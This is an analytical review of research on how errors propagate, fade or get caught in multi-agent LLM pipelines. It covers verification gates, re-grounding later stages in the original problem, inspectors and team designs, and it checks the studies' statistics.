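Without any checks, 96.8% of the wrong figures were present after the first stage and 60.7% were in the final text. The number of errors therefore fell, although the paper's title suggests a snowball effect. The agents had no way to recognise the figures as wrong, so they probably lost many of them by leaving out detail, and may have left out correct figures just as often.

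A GPT-4o judge recognised 72.0% of the wrong figures after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. Singh and Pawar conclude that each change of form makes errors harder to detect. But these percentages correspond to 249 and 176 of all 346 wrong figures, so they seem to include figures that were no longer there. If the judge could recognise only the figures still present (335 after the first stage and 210 after the last), its detection rate rose from 74% to 84%.

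That calculation probably overcorrects. The text may have lost the $71.2 billion but kept the 20% growth rate, which the judge can still recognise as an error. The remaining errors were plausibly harder to see, but the drop of 21 percentage points overstates how much harder, because some errors were no longer in the text.

Tracking individual figures suggests that those that became unrecognisable usually, but not always, stayed that way. At least one of the study's detection methods recognised 244 of the figures at every stage. Another 39 were recognisable at the first two stages but not the third, and 8 of these became recognisable again in the final text.

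Recognition of the errors also depends on the judge's ability. Four other models, tested on the first stage only, recognised between 51% (Llama 3 70B) and 87% (Qwen3.5 397B) of the errors. They did best on percentages, where a shift of several points often looks implausible, and worse on dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar project that even the Qwen model would recognise only 60% to 65% at the last stage, but they did not measure this.

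### Where to put the check

The study compares three versions of the pipeline:

| Checks | Wrong figures in the final text | Share of 346 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 60.7% |
| One check at the end | 202 | 58.4% |
| Gates between stages | 56 | 16.2% |

The gates compare the figures in a stage's output with reference values and allow a difference of up to 2%. When a figure is wrong, the gate adds an instruction for the next agent to use the correct one. The three gates don't call a language model and add about 0.9 seconds in total. With them, 96 of the 140 reports contained no wrong figures, compared with 28 without them. The gates removed 163 wrong figures that survived in the unchecked pipeline, and only 9 figures were wrong with the gates but not without them, so chance can't explain the difference.

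The check at the end used the same tools but removed only eight more figures than no check at all. Singh and Pawar's explanation is that most of the errors had by then turned into prose that the tools couldn't match with a reference value. Another possible reason is that no agent follows the reviewer to read its notes and revise the text. A fairer test would send the finished report back for correction. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes such a check, which reopens an agent's work when the agent tries to finish. The results are therefore strong evidence for checking while later agents can still act, but weaker evidence that a late check must fail.

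The experiment also favours the first gate, because every wrong figure entered directly before it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of where to place checks, distinguishes errors that a stage inherits from errors that it creates. Checking a stage's inputs can't remove the errors that the stage creates. If the analyst had the right costs but miscalculated the growth rate, the error would arise after the first gate, and only a later gate could catch it.

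Many working systems also lack the reference values. A company with the correct figures in a database can check every number against them, or have the writer take the numbers directly from the database. When the researcher's notes come from a scanned contract or a web page, there may be no second copy to check them against. The tests also included no alterations below 5%, which Singh and Pawar expect the gates to catch less often.

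### The survival formula

To predict how many errors remain, Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that get past each gate. These are 24.6% at the first gate, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

The formula predicts that 10.6% of the wrong figures survive, but 16.2% did. It assumes that the gates miss errors independently, so the second gate has the same chance of catching an error whether or not the first one missed it. The three gates together would then catch 89.4% of the wrong figures, but they caught 76.9%.

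The first gate alone caught 75.4%, or about 261 figures, and all three together caught 266. The second and third gates added only about five because they mostly caught errors that the first had also caught. Independent gates would have added 48. The overlap is unsurprising, since all three gates use the same method, and a figure without a matching reference value can get past them all. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* likewise cautions that results that assume independent checks don't automatically apply when the checks fail together.

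The formula also leaves out the figures that disappear without any check. If the figures that the gates missed had the same 60.7% chance of surviving as in the unchecked pipeline, the prediction would fall to 6.4%, even further from the measured 16.2%. Counting only the first gate and this natural loss gives a closer prediction of 14.9% (0.246 × 0.607). For a pipeline like this one, a second gate is worth adding mainly if it uses a different method or checks for errors that arise later.

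### What the gates cost

The average quality score fell from 4.44 without the gates to 3.93 with them, mainly because the gates often removed a wrong figure without getting the right one into the report. They flagged 76.9% of the wrong figures, but the correct value replaced only 54.0%. When a figure was removed but not replaced, the writer had to work around the gap. False alarms were rare, at 0.4%.

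The score measures internal consistency, and the model that assigned it didn't have the correct figures. A fluent report built on the wrong figure of $71.2 billion can therefore score higher than an accurate one with a number missing. The lower score reflects a real loss for a reader who needs the number, but it doesn't mean the reports became less reliable. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value into the next agent's input instead of relying on the agent to follow a note.

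### A chain in which errors faded

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied models' own errors. In 500 runs, two or three models wrote in turn on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers split each text into single claims and gave the text a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported claims.

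In the chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the last. The researchers scored factual accuracy separately, and it also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. They conclude that later models remove errors but also lose some correct information.

The order of the models complicates this result. The published average for each model is identical to the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The fall could therefore mean that later models corrected the text, or that Llama's texts get lower scores wherever it writes. A further test tried all six orders, and averaging the two orders that end with the same model helps to separate the explanations:

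| Text | Hallucination score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First text, by GPT-5.3 | 0.422 | 0.789 |
| Last text, by GPT-5.3 | 0.332 | 0.790 |
| Last text, by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.295 | 0.779 |
| Last text, by Llama 3 70B | 0.267 | 0.771 |

GPT-5.3 scored 0.09 lower when it wrote last instead of first. That is about 60% of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment, and the change of model can explain the rest. GPT-5.3 was equally accurate in both positions, so the small loss of accuracy probably came from Llama, not from repeated revision.

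Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive texts. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, made 19.4% less wrong, left 21.3% as wrong as before and deleted 11.4%. Only 7.3% became worse. These shares are consistent with a chain that damps errors, but the score is a poor test for wrong figures because it depends partly on comparing embeddings, which barely change when a number does.

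The two studies may be compatible. Training data covers photosynthesis extensively, so a model can often correct a false claim about it without consulting a source. It is much less likely to be able to correct a report that gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Errors that a later stage can correct from training have a fair chance of fading, but an error that can be found only by checking the accounts tends to persist until an agent leaves it out.

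### Repeated translation and rewriting

Longer chains show whether errors build up faster as the number of steps grows. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news story, slabs fell off a lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000, and the driver was fined. After ten rounds through Thai, the story described a bus that was fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 rounds, a small car received it.

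The number 50,000 remained in the text through all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. A check that compared only the numbers with the original, and not the currency, would have approved it every time. In the financial pipeline, such a check would also miss a correct figure that the writer had attached to the wrong year.

In the hardest test, which used two models and four intermediate languages, most of the loss came early. The score for facts that the original text supported had fallen to 0.054 out of 1 after ten rounds, and it was 0.04 after 100. Translation through French did much less damage than translation through Thai. With a temperature close to zero, one model's French translations lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilized. Stricter instructions to keep the meaning also helped. These models are now old and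 small, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain without changing its subject. For example, a radiology report may say that lung disease possibly explains a finding, and a paraphrase may say that lung disease explains it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences and then paraphrase their own output, up to five times. A separate model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgments matched the average human judgment more closely than a typical person's did.

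With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. With radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. Belem and colleagues describe this as compounding, but 40% is less than steady accumulation would produce. If each rewrite raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences and none lowered it again, the share after five would be 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%. The direction of the change is the greater concern for a report-writing chain, because most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A writer could turn an analyst's rough estimate into a firm statement, which gives the reviewer less reason to question it.

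A low temperature helped in the translation test, but here it led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. Three instructions together, including an explicit one to preserve certainty, reduced the share of scientific paraphrases that altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% and made increases about as common as decreases.

### Repeated editing by stronger models

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. A model first made a change, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense. In a new session, it was told to reverse the change, in this case by merging the files. A perfect model would restore the original document. Each run had ten of these round trips, and each session received the current documents but not the original, so errors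 could carry over as they do in a strict pipeline.

After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. The scoring programs for each document type could distinguish a changed quantity from a harmless reordering, so these figures are better evidence than embedding distances would be.

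In a typical run, the decline came in sudden drops. Documents often came through one round trip almost unchanged and then lost 10 points or more in another. These drops account for about 80% of the damage, and 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one. A few successful edits are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe, much as a small test can miss a rare jump at a threshold.

The damage accumulated at a slowing rate. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. It would have kept only 56% if every round trip had lost the same proportion as the first. In longer runs, the share it kept fell below 60% after 100 edits, and the losses continued to slow but didn't stop.

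Laban and colleagues write that the effect of document size "snowballs". Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. The harm from a larger document therefore grew less than proportionally, about fivefold over ten times as many edits. The four models tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code ended about six points lower on average than without them, although the researchers used a basic agent and a better one might do more with the tools.

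## Showing later stages the original problem

In Laban and colleagues' editing tests, the model had no original to compare its documents with. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps after a fault to give later stages the original problem again, which is called re-grounding. On three of four small models, re-grounding doubled or tripled the share of accuracy that a strict pipeline kept. It seems to work mainly because later stages can then solve the whole problem themselves, which raises the question of why such a task should be split into stages.

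### A false step in the first of four stages

The pipeline solves arithmetic word problems in four stages: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, carrying it out, and formatting the answer. In every faulty run, a program adds a false intermediate step and a wrong final answer to the extraction stage's message.

One of the problems, listed in Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets*, concerns sheep in three cities. Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 6,314,246. The question is how many they have together. This table shows how the problem could pass through the stages, with invented messages:

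| Stage | No fault | Fault, strict | Fault, re-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Charleston = 4 × Seattle, Toulouse = 2 × Charleston | "Charleston has 12,628,492. Answer: 44,199,722" | The same false message |
| Set up | 13 × 6,314,246 | Total = 44,199,722 | Reads "4 times" in the problem and writes 13 × 6,314,246 |
| Compute | 82,085,198 | 44,199,722 | 82,085,198 |
| Format | 82,085,198 | 44,199,722 | 82,085,198 |

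The false step doubles Seattle's number instead of multiplying it by four. Nothing in the false message contradicts this, so a stage that sees only the message has no basis for detecting the error.

The 120 problems are the first ones in GSM-Hard, a test that *PAL* (2022) introduced. It consists of school math problems with some numbers replaced by much larger ones and the answers recalculated, mostly by program. Some of the altered problems make no sense. In one, a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day bakes with 4,933,828 of them, and the expected answer is a daily income of about minus $10 million. *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024) also found errors in the answer key. A perfect solver might therefore score below 100%, but all versions of the pipeline face the same problems.

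Bu and colleagues ran the pipeline with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters. They set the temperature to zero and switched off reasoning in models that supported it.

### Each version needs its own fault-free run

The next table gives retention (accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it) for the strict pipeline and for a version in which all three later stages receive the original problem.

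| Model | Strict, no fault | Strict, fault | Retention | Re-grounded, no fault | Re-grounded, fault | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 0.289 | 80.8% | 57.5% | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 0.230 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.667 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 0.957 |

Retention has to compare accuracy with and without the fault on the same version of the pipeline, because re-grounding can also improve fault-free accuracy. On Qwen3-14B, it raised fault-free accuracy from 56.7% to 86.7%. Dividing the re-grounded pipeline's 60.0% accuracy with the fault by the strict pipeline's fault-free 56.7% would give a retention of 1.06, wrongly suggesting that the fault improved the system. The same mistake would give 1.83 for Llama.

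When the fault was present, the strict pipeline solved 19% to 21% of the problems with each of the first three models, so their retention ratios differ almost entirely because their fault-free accuracy differs. Phi-4's ratio of 0.230 therefore doesn't show that it is easier to mislead than Qwen3-14B, since Phi-4 had higher fault-free accuracy.

The benefit looks different when measured by the percentage points lost to the fault. Re-grounding cut this loss from 64 points to 24 on Phi-4 and from 49 to 23 on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, the loss fell only from 36 to 27, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the benefit for that model came from improving a pipeline that already worked badly without any fault.

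Llama's results provide little evidence about the effects of faults. Its strict pipeline solved 24 problems without the fault and 16 with it, which is not clear evidence that the fault did harm. Its high retention mostly reflects how few problems it could solve even without the fault.

### Most of the benefit comes from one stage

Bu and colleagues also re-grounded the later stages one at a time, starting with the one that receives the false message.

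| Re-grounded stages, Qwen3-14B | No fault | Fault | Retention | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 | 918 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 53.3% | 0.762 | 977 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 | 1,066 |
| 3 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 | 1,133 |

Re-grounding the set-up stage adds about 60 tokens per problem, or 6.5%, and brings most of the recovery. The other models also gained most from the first re-grounded stage. Re-grounding a second stage let Qwen3-14B solve eight more problems with the fault and 20 more without it. Retention fell because the fault-free score rose more. Bu and colleagues' statement that the stages after the first "buy nothing" is therefore true only of retention. For an engineer who wants correct answers, two re-grounded stages are better than one here, despite the lower retention.

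In a separate test, the researchers moved the fault to other stages of the strict pipeline on Qwen3-14B. Accuracy was 20.8% with the fault in the first stage, 20.0% in the second, 32.5% in the third and 1.7% in the last. The fault in the last stage did the most harm, presumably because no later stage could correct it or leave it out. In Wang and colleagues' noise tests, too, the earliest fault was not the most harmful.

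### Blanking out the problem's words

Re-grounding makes the prompt longer, and models sometimes do better with a longer prompt regardless of the extra text's content. To test this explanation, Bu and colleagues re-grounded all three later stages but replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. This kept the number of word slots the same and changed the number of tokens by at most 10%.

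With every word blanked out, Qwen3-14B solved 19.2% of the faulty problems, about the same as the strict pipeline's 20.8%. As a share of the fully re-grounded pipeline's fault-free accuracy, its score rose steadily with the visible text:

| Words visible | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fault-free accuracy | 0.221 | 0.269 | 0.433 | 0.558 | 0.692 |

The other three models also recovered more as more words became visible. Phi-4 did far worse with the blanked prompt than with the complete one, even though the blanked prompt was slightly longer, so prompt length can't explain the recovery.

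The smooth rise in the average probably hides a threshold in each problem. A solver needs three quantities to answer the sheep question: "twice", "4" and "6314246". If a quarter of the words are blanked at random, the probability that all three remain is 0.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 42%. One missing number can make a problem unsolvable, even when most of its text remains.

Bu and colleagues use the term re-derivability for the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs from the original problem. The idea comes from *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), which applies it to the memory of a single agent. After a later correction, the agent can recalculate if its memory keeps the facts behind a conclusion, but not if it keeps only the conclusion.

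### Models that follow the false message anyway

A stage that receives the original problem can still fail if it relies on the false message. Qwen3-14B left 45 problems unsolved after the fault, no matter how many stages received the original problem. It solved 29 of these when given the problem in a single direct call.

The clearest exception is a grid-navigation task. Without a fault, the strict pipelines solved 93% to 100% of these tasks. With the fault, retention was only 0.225 on Qwen3-14B, 0.084 on Qwen3-8B and 0.058 on Phi-4, even when every later stage was re-grounded. These models were given the full task but usually gave a wrong answer. The results suggest that re-derivability is necessary but not sufficient for recovery, although the paper's title says it "decides" what a pipeline recovers.

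To measure how much the false message misled later stages, Bu and colleagues replaced it with a short line that contained no information, while still showing all later stages the original problem. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 79.2% and Llama's from 36.7% to 49.2%. The two Qwen models showed no clear difference.

Meaningless text as long as the original message lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 40.8%, well below the 60.0% it reached with the false message. Bu and colleagues take this as evidence that the false message still contained something useful. But accuracy was 57.5% with the short line, which was just as meaningless, so the long filler itself seems to have harmed the model.

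The prompts may also have limited recovery. Each re-grounded stage received the original problem and an old instruction stating that it did not have it. A stage that acted on this instruction might have relied on the earlier message. The researchers disclose this contradiction but did not test a corrected prompt.

### Inspectors with and without the source

A common way to protect a pipeline is to add an inspector, an agent that reviews the other agents' work. Bu and colleagues compared an inspector that could see the original problem with one that could not. All columns except the last show accuracy with the fault.

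| Model | No inspector | Inspector without the problem | Inspector with the problem | One direct call, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

On the two Qwen models, the inspector without access to the original problem did not change any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Adding this inspector to pipelines with no fault lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3% and Llama's from 20.0% to 6.7%.

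The inspector that saw the original problem was nearly as accurate as one direct call, so it may have been solving the problem again rather than finding the mistake. Some of its advantage over the other inspector may also have come from the other later stages, since the label of its fault-free comparison suggests that they could see the problem too. If so, the fairer comparison is with the re-grounded pipeline without an inspector, which scored 60.0% on Qwen3-14B. The inspector would then account for about 22 of the 61 points.

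*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) found a similar difference in a task with ordinary reports instead of injected faults. A service centre can handle most of its appointments itself and needs outside providers for the rest. Specialists read the providers' records and send short reports to a planner. A specialist might report that one provider is unavailable without saying whether another is free.

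The planner made the correct decision in five of eight cases. A reviewer who saw only the plan and the reports also got five right, while a reviewer who could open the records got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records. Eight cases is a small sample, but Ao and colleagues also calculated the best decision possible from the reports alone. The planner and the reviewer without the records made that decision every time, and its average error probability was still 45%. More thought could not have improved their decisions, because the missing facts were only in the records.

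The reviewer in the financial pipeline, which could not see the accounts, had the same limitation.

### The full history contains the fault

Another remedy is to give every stage all earlier messages instead of only the latest one. This preserves details that a middle stage might drop. On Qwen3-14B, it raised fault-free accuracy from 56.7% to 78.3%.

With the fault, however, accuracy was 21.7%, almost the same as the strict pipeline's 20.8%. The fault is in the first message, so every later stage receives it in the history, which contains no correct version. When the fault was present, the other three models were slightly less accurate with the full history than without it. When Bu and colleagues added the original problem to the history, retention rose to between 0.66 and 0.71 on all four models.

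The history would probably be more useful if the fault entered later. If the compute stage made a mistake, the formatting stage could refer to a correct extraction. Bu and colleagues didn't test the history with later faults.

The strict pipeline may not be typical of working systems. Bu and colleagues point out that no widely used framework restricts each stage to the previous message by default. AutoGen's group chat and ChatDev, for example, pass along the task with the previous message. Such systems already have part of the protection that re-grounding adds, so their losses may be smaller than those of the strict pipeline.

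### When one call is enough

With no faults, one direct call beat the strict four-stage pipeline by 26.7 percentage points on Qwen3-14B, 12.5 on Qwen3-8B and 31.7 on Llama. On Phi-4, the pipeline was 5.8 points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When all later stages were re-grounded in the original problem, the pipeline matched the direct call on every model except Llama, where it remained 13.3 points behind.

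The size of the deficit depended on how the researchers divided the task. A three-stage version, in which the model understands the problem, solves it and states the answer, was within five points of the direct call on all four models. But the fault damaged it more than the four-stage pipeline on each model, leaving retention between 0.040 and 0.232. Re-grounding raised retention to 0.647 on Qwen3-14B but only to 0.293 on Qwen3-8B. The retention of about 0.7 in the main experiment is therefore not a general estimate of what re-grounding achieves.

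The 2026 paper *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from such a division. It applies the data processing inequality to messages between agents and concludes that an agent that uses the whole context perfectly can do at least as well as one that sees only a message based on that context.

Splitting a short problem that fits in one call adds points where information can be lost and provides no new information. Re-grounding fixes this by letting a later stage redo the earlier work, which may make the earlier stage unnecessary. The case for a pipeline is stronger when its stages have different tools or permissions. For example, the office assistant can't answer the holiday question in one call, because the number of unused days is in a database.

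That example also shows that re-grounding can't reveal an error if the original problem lacks the information needed to check it. An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it, but the employee's question doesn't contain the number of days. If the personnel database wrongly returns four days instead of seven, the composer would need the database record or another source for the number to catch the error.

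### How far the results apply

The main effect is too large to be chance. On Qwen3-14B, re-grounding all later stages gained 50 problems and lost 3, while repeating the runs changed the outcome of at most 4 problems in any version. Bu and colleagues wrote their analysis plan after seeing the accuracy of all four models, which weakens the support it provides. They disclose this and don't call the study preregistered. Their statistical tests therefore confirm a direction they already knew. Retention also missed their original target of 0.9.

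The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply elsewhere. The study used small non-reasoning models, one kind of fault and mostly short arithmetic problems. The fault was also blatant, since it supplied a final answer that a stage could copy. A reasoning model might check the message against the problem more carefully, or might notice that something is wrong even in a strict pipeline. No comparable experiment has yet tested the strongest current models while varying whether later stages can see the original problem after a fault.

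### Longer tasks can favour a split

Handling a long task in a single call can also lead to errors, because models often make more mistakes as their context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs these errors against the information lost when one agent passes its work to another. Splitting the task between agents helps when a fresh context prevents more errors than the handoff causes.

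They tested this on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model set to low effort. One version kept the whole ledger in a single conversation. The other gave each agent five transactions and a note from the previous agent with the current balance, open holds and recent transactions. They ran 100 ledgers of each length and counted how often the final balance was exactly right:

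| Transactions | One conversation | A new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the single conversation, the error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000. Anchan and Sen predicted from separate measurements that splitting would start to help at about 10 transactions, but they tested no ledgers that short. The split system passed the next agent a precise list of what it needed, which a strict pipeline with free-form messages may not do.

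The notes could still carry a mistake forward. Some transactions were fees calculated as a percentage of the balance. In the split system, the share of wrong fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. Only 3 of 55 late fees were wrong when the balance before them was correct, about the same rate as early in the ledger, compared with 283 of 340 when that balance was wrong. The agents were still applying the right method, but to a wrong balance, so one persistent error made many later results wrong.

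Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had to work out investors' transactions from long price tables. Voting over several attempts scored 57.0. A system designed by experts, with separate agents to extract and calculate each investor's figures, scored 96.5 and cost 16% more. The same design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6. This audit and the ledger experiment show that splitting up long tasks can help, but neither injected faults, so they don't show how well such systems recover when an early stage goes wrong.

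## Single agents, unconnected teams and coordinated teams

When a task is split between agents, the connections between them affect whether one agent's mistake reaches the final answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Its best-known result is that unconnected agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures do not mean that unconnected teams fail 17 times as often, or that a small change grows 17-fold.

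### Five designs on the same tasks

The original study tested nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, in all five designs on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 combinations. The latest version, from April 2026, adds two benchmarks and has 260 combinations.

In an independent team, three agents each work alone, and a final step merges their results without a vote or any cross-checking. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work to three agents and reviews what they return, for up to five rounds. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also exchange some messages directly. All designs had the same tools and about the same total number of tokens, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens to reason with than the single agent.

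This table gives the average percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

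Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. They did worst on crafting, where every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. Extra agents help little once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, which was the statistical result that held up best in the researchers' checks.

Independent teams usually did worse than a single agent, but not always. On web research with newer models, an independent team scored higher than a single agent with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%), but lower with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%).

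### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The first version of the study defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's failure rate. A ratio of 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails at most 1/17.2 = 5.8% of the time. Across the four original benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that never solved a task would have a ratio of only 1/0.534 = 1.9.

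The latest version separates two measures. The ratio of failure rates is now about 1.1 to 1.3, and the 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" factors, which Kim and colleagues derive from the tokens in the traces and describe as extra computational work. They give no formula. The factors can't refer to the total work, because independent teams took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent, while centralised teams took 3.8 times as many. The published results allow a comparison of four measures, each relative to a single agent:

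| Measure | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level factor | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failed tasks, four original benchmarks | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Turns | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The 0.77 is an average over the three designs in which agents communicate. By that measure, coordination reduced errors by almost a quarter. The trace-level factor for the same designs is well above 1, so it doesn't measure the number of mistakes in the result.

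It also had no significant relation to success in the researchers' regression after they accounted for other differences between designs (p = 0.66). This is weak evidence in either direction, because they used one value per design for all benchmarks, and with only five values it is hard to separate the effect of errors from the designs' other differences.

No sensitivity ratio can be calculated from the study because the researchers did not introduce a change and compare the result with a clean run. The study also has no team arranged as a one-way chain. In an independent team, the agents never read each other's work, so a mistake can enter the merged answer but can't pass from one agent to the next. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about the study, warns that "a single error can cascade throughout a workflow", which may be true but was not tested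 in this experiment.

The rates for different kinds of error are more useful:

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Earlier information left out | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |

Independent teams made each kind of error about as often as single agents did. Coordinators helped most with omissions and least with numerical errors, which fits the earlier evidence that agents have trouble noticing a plausible wrong figure. In hybrid teams, the rate of numerical errors rose to 26.4%.

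### Failures that begin with the planner

A chain of specialised agents shows more directly how mistakes pass between stages. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), a planner proposed an answer to each of 673 multiple-choice questions, an executor solved the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed both. Eight versions of the chain combined GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in different orders.

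Barrak reports that the "vast majority" of unrecoverable failures began with the planner, but gives no percentage. The published figures allow an estimate for one of the three question sets, AGIEval, which consists of exam questions. Barrak labels the rates of repair and harm as totals for the whole study, but they match the AGIEval runs exactly:

| AGIEval, 2,104 runs | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the planner | 377 |
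| Wrong answers that a later agent corrected | 179 |
| Correct answers that a later agent spoiled | 30 |
| Wrong final answers | 228 |

A failure can begin after the planner only if a later agent changes a correct answer to a wrong one, which happened 30 times. So at least 198 of the 228 failures (87%) began with the planner. The chain still damped errors overall, since the number of wrong answers fell by 40% between the first stage and the last.

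The 87% overstates the planner's influence. Barrak's rule attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong. But the executor and the critic also see the question, so each could have solved it independently. If a question is too hard for all three, the failure is still attributed to the planner, even if its answer had no effect on the others. Measuring that effect would require paired runs.

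### Structured handoffs and the last agent

Barrak also compared a simple chain, which passes on only the question and the current answer, with one that validates each agent's output and passes it on in a fixed format. The structured version's effect on accuracy ranged from −2.3 to +36.2 percentage points. The median change across the 24 combinations of chain and question set was 1.6 points, so the large gains are exceptions.

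The largest gain was on programming questions with Claude in all three roles, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Most of this gain probably did not come from the handoffs, because in the structured chains Claude was already right 96% of the time as planner, before any handoff. Claude answering alone was right only 54% of the time. A different prompt or answer format for the first agent would explain this difference better than safer communication between agents.

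In the simple chains, a weaker final agent could also lower accuracy. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the same questions correctly. When two Gemini agents worked first and GPT-4o acted as critic, accuracy fell to 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o achieved alone, apparently because GPT-4o replaced many correct answers with its own. With structured handoffs, the same three agents scored 98.4%.

Such an agent would have a low sensitivity ratio, but only because it ignores earlier work, including correct answers from a better model. The order of the models therefore matters, and a weak reviewer allowed to overwrite answers can be worse than no reviewer.

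### Faults in linear chains and closed loops

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected faults into three multi-agent systems to see which layouts could cope with them. They altered the agents' prompts, intercepted and rewrote their outputs, or changed where messages went. There were 15 faults:

| Part of the system | Faults |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that can't be carried out; a plan without key details |
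| Memory | Deleted messages; a history cut too short |
| Reasoning | A plausible false statement |
| Tool use | The wrong tool; a wrong value; an invalid format |
| Roles | Conflicting roles; an order to trust another agent completely |
| User's request | Contradictory demands; vague wording |
| Messages | Returned to the sender; repeated many times; sent to the wrong agents |

Designs with closed loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. In a linear workflow, an agent that finds a mistake in an earlier stage's work may have no way to send it back, as with the reviewer at the end of the financial pipeline. In a loop, the agent can send it back to the one that made the mistake.

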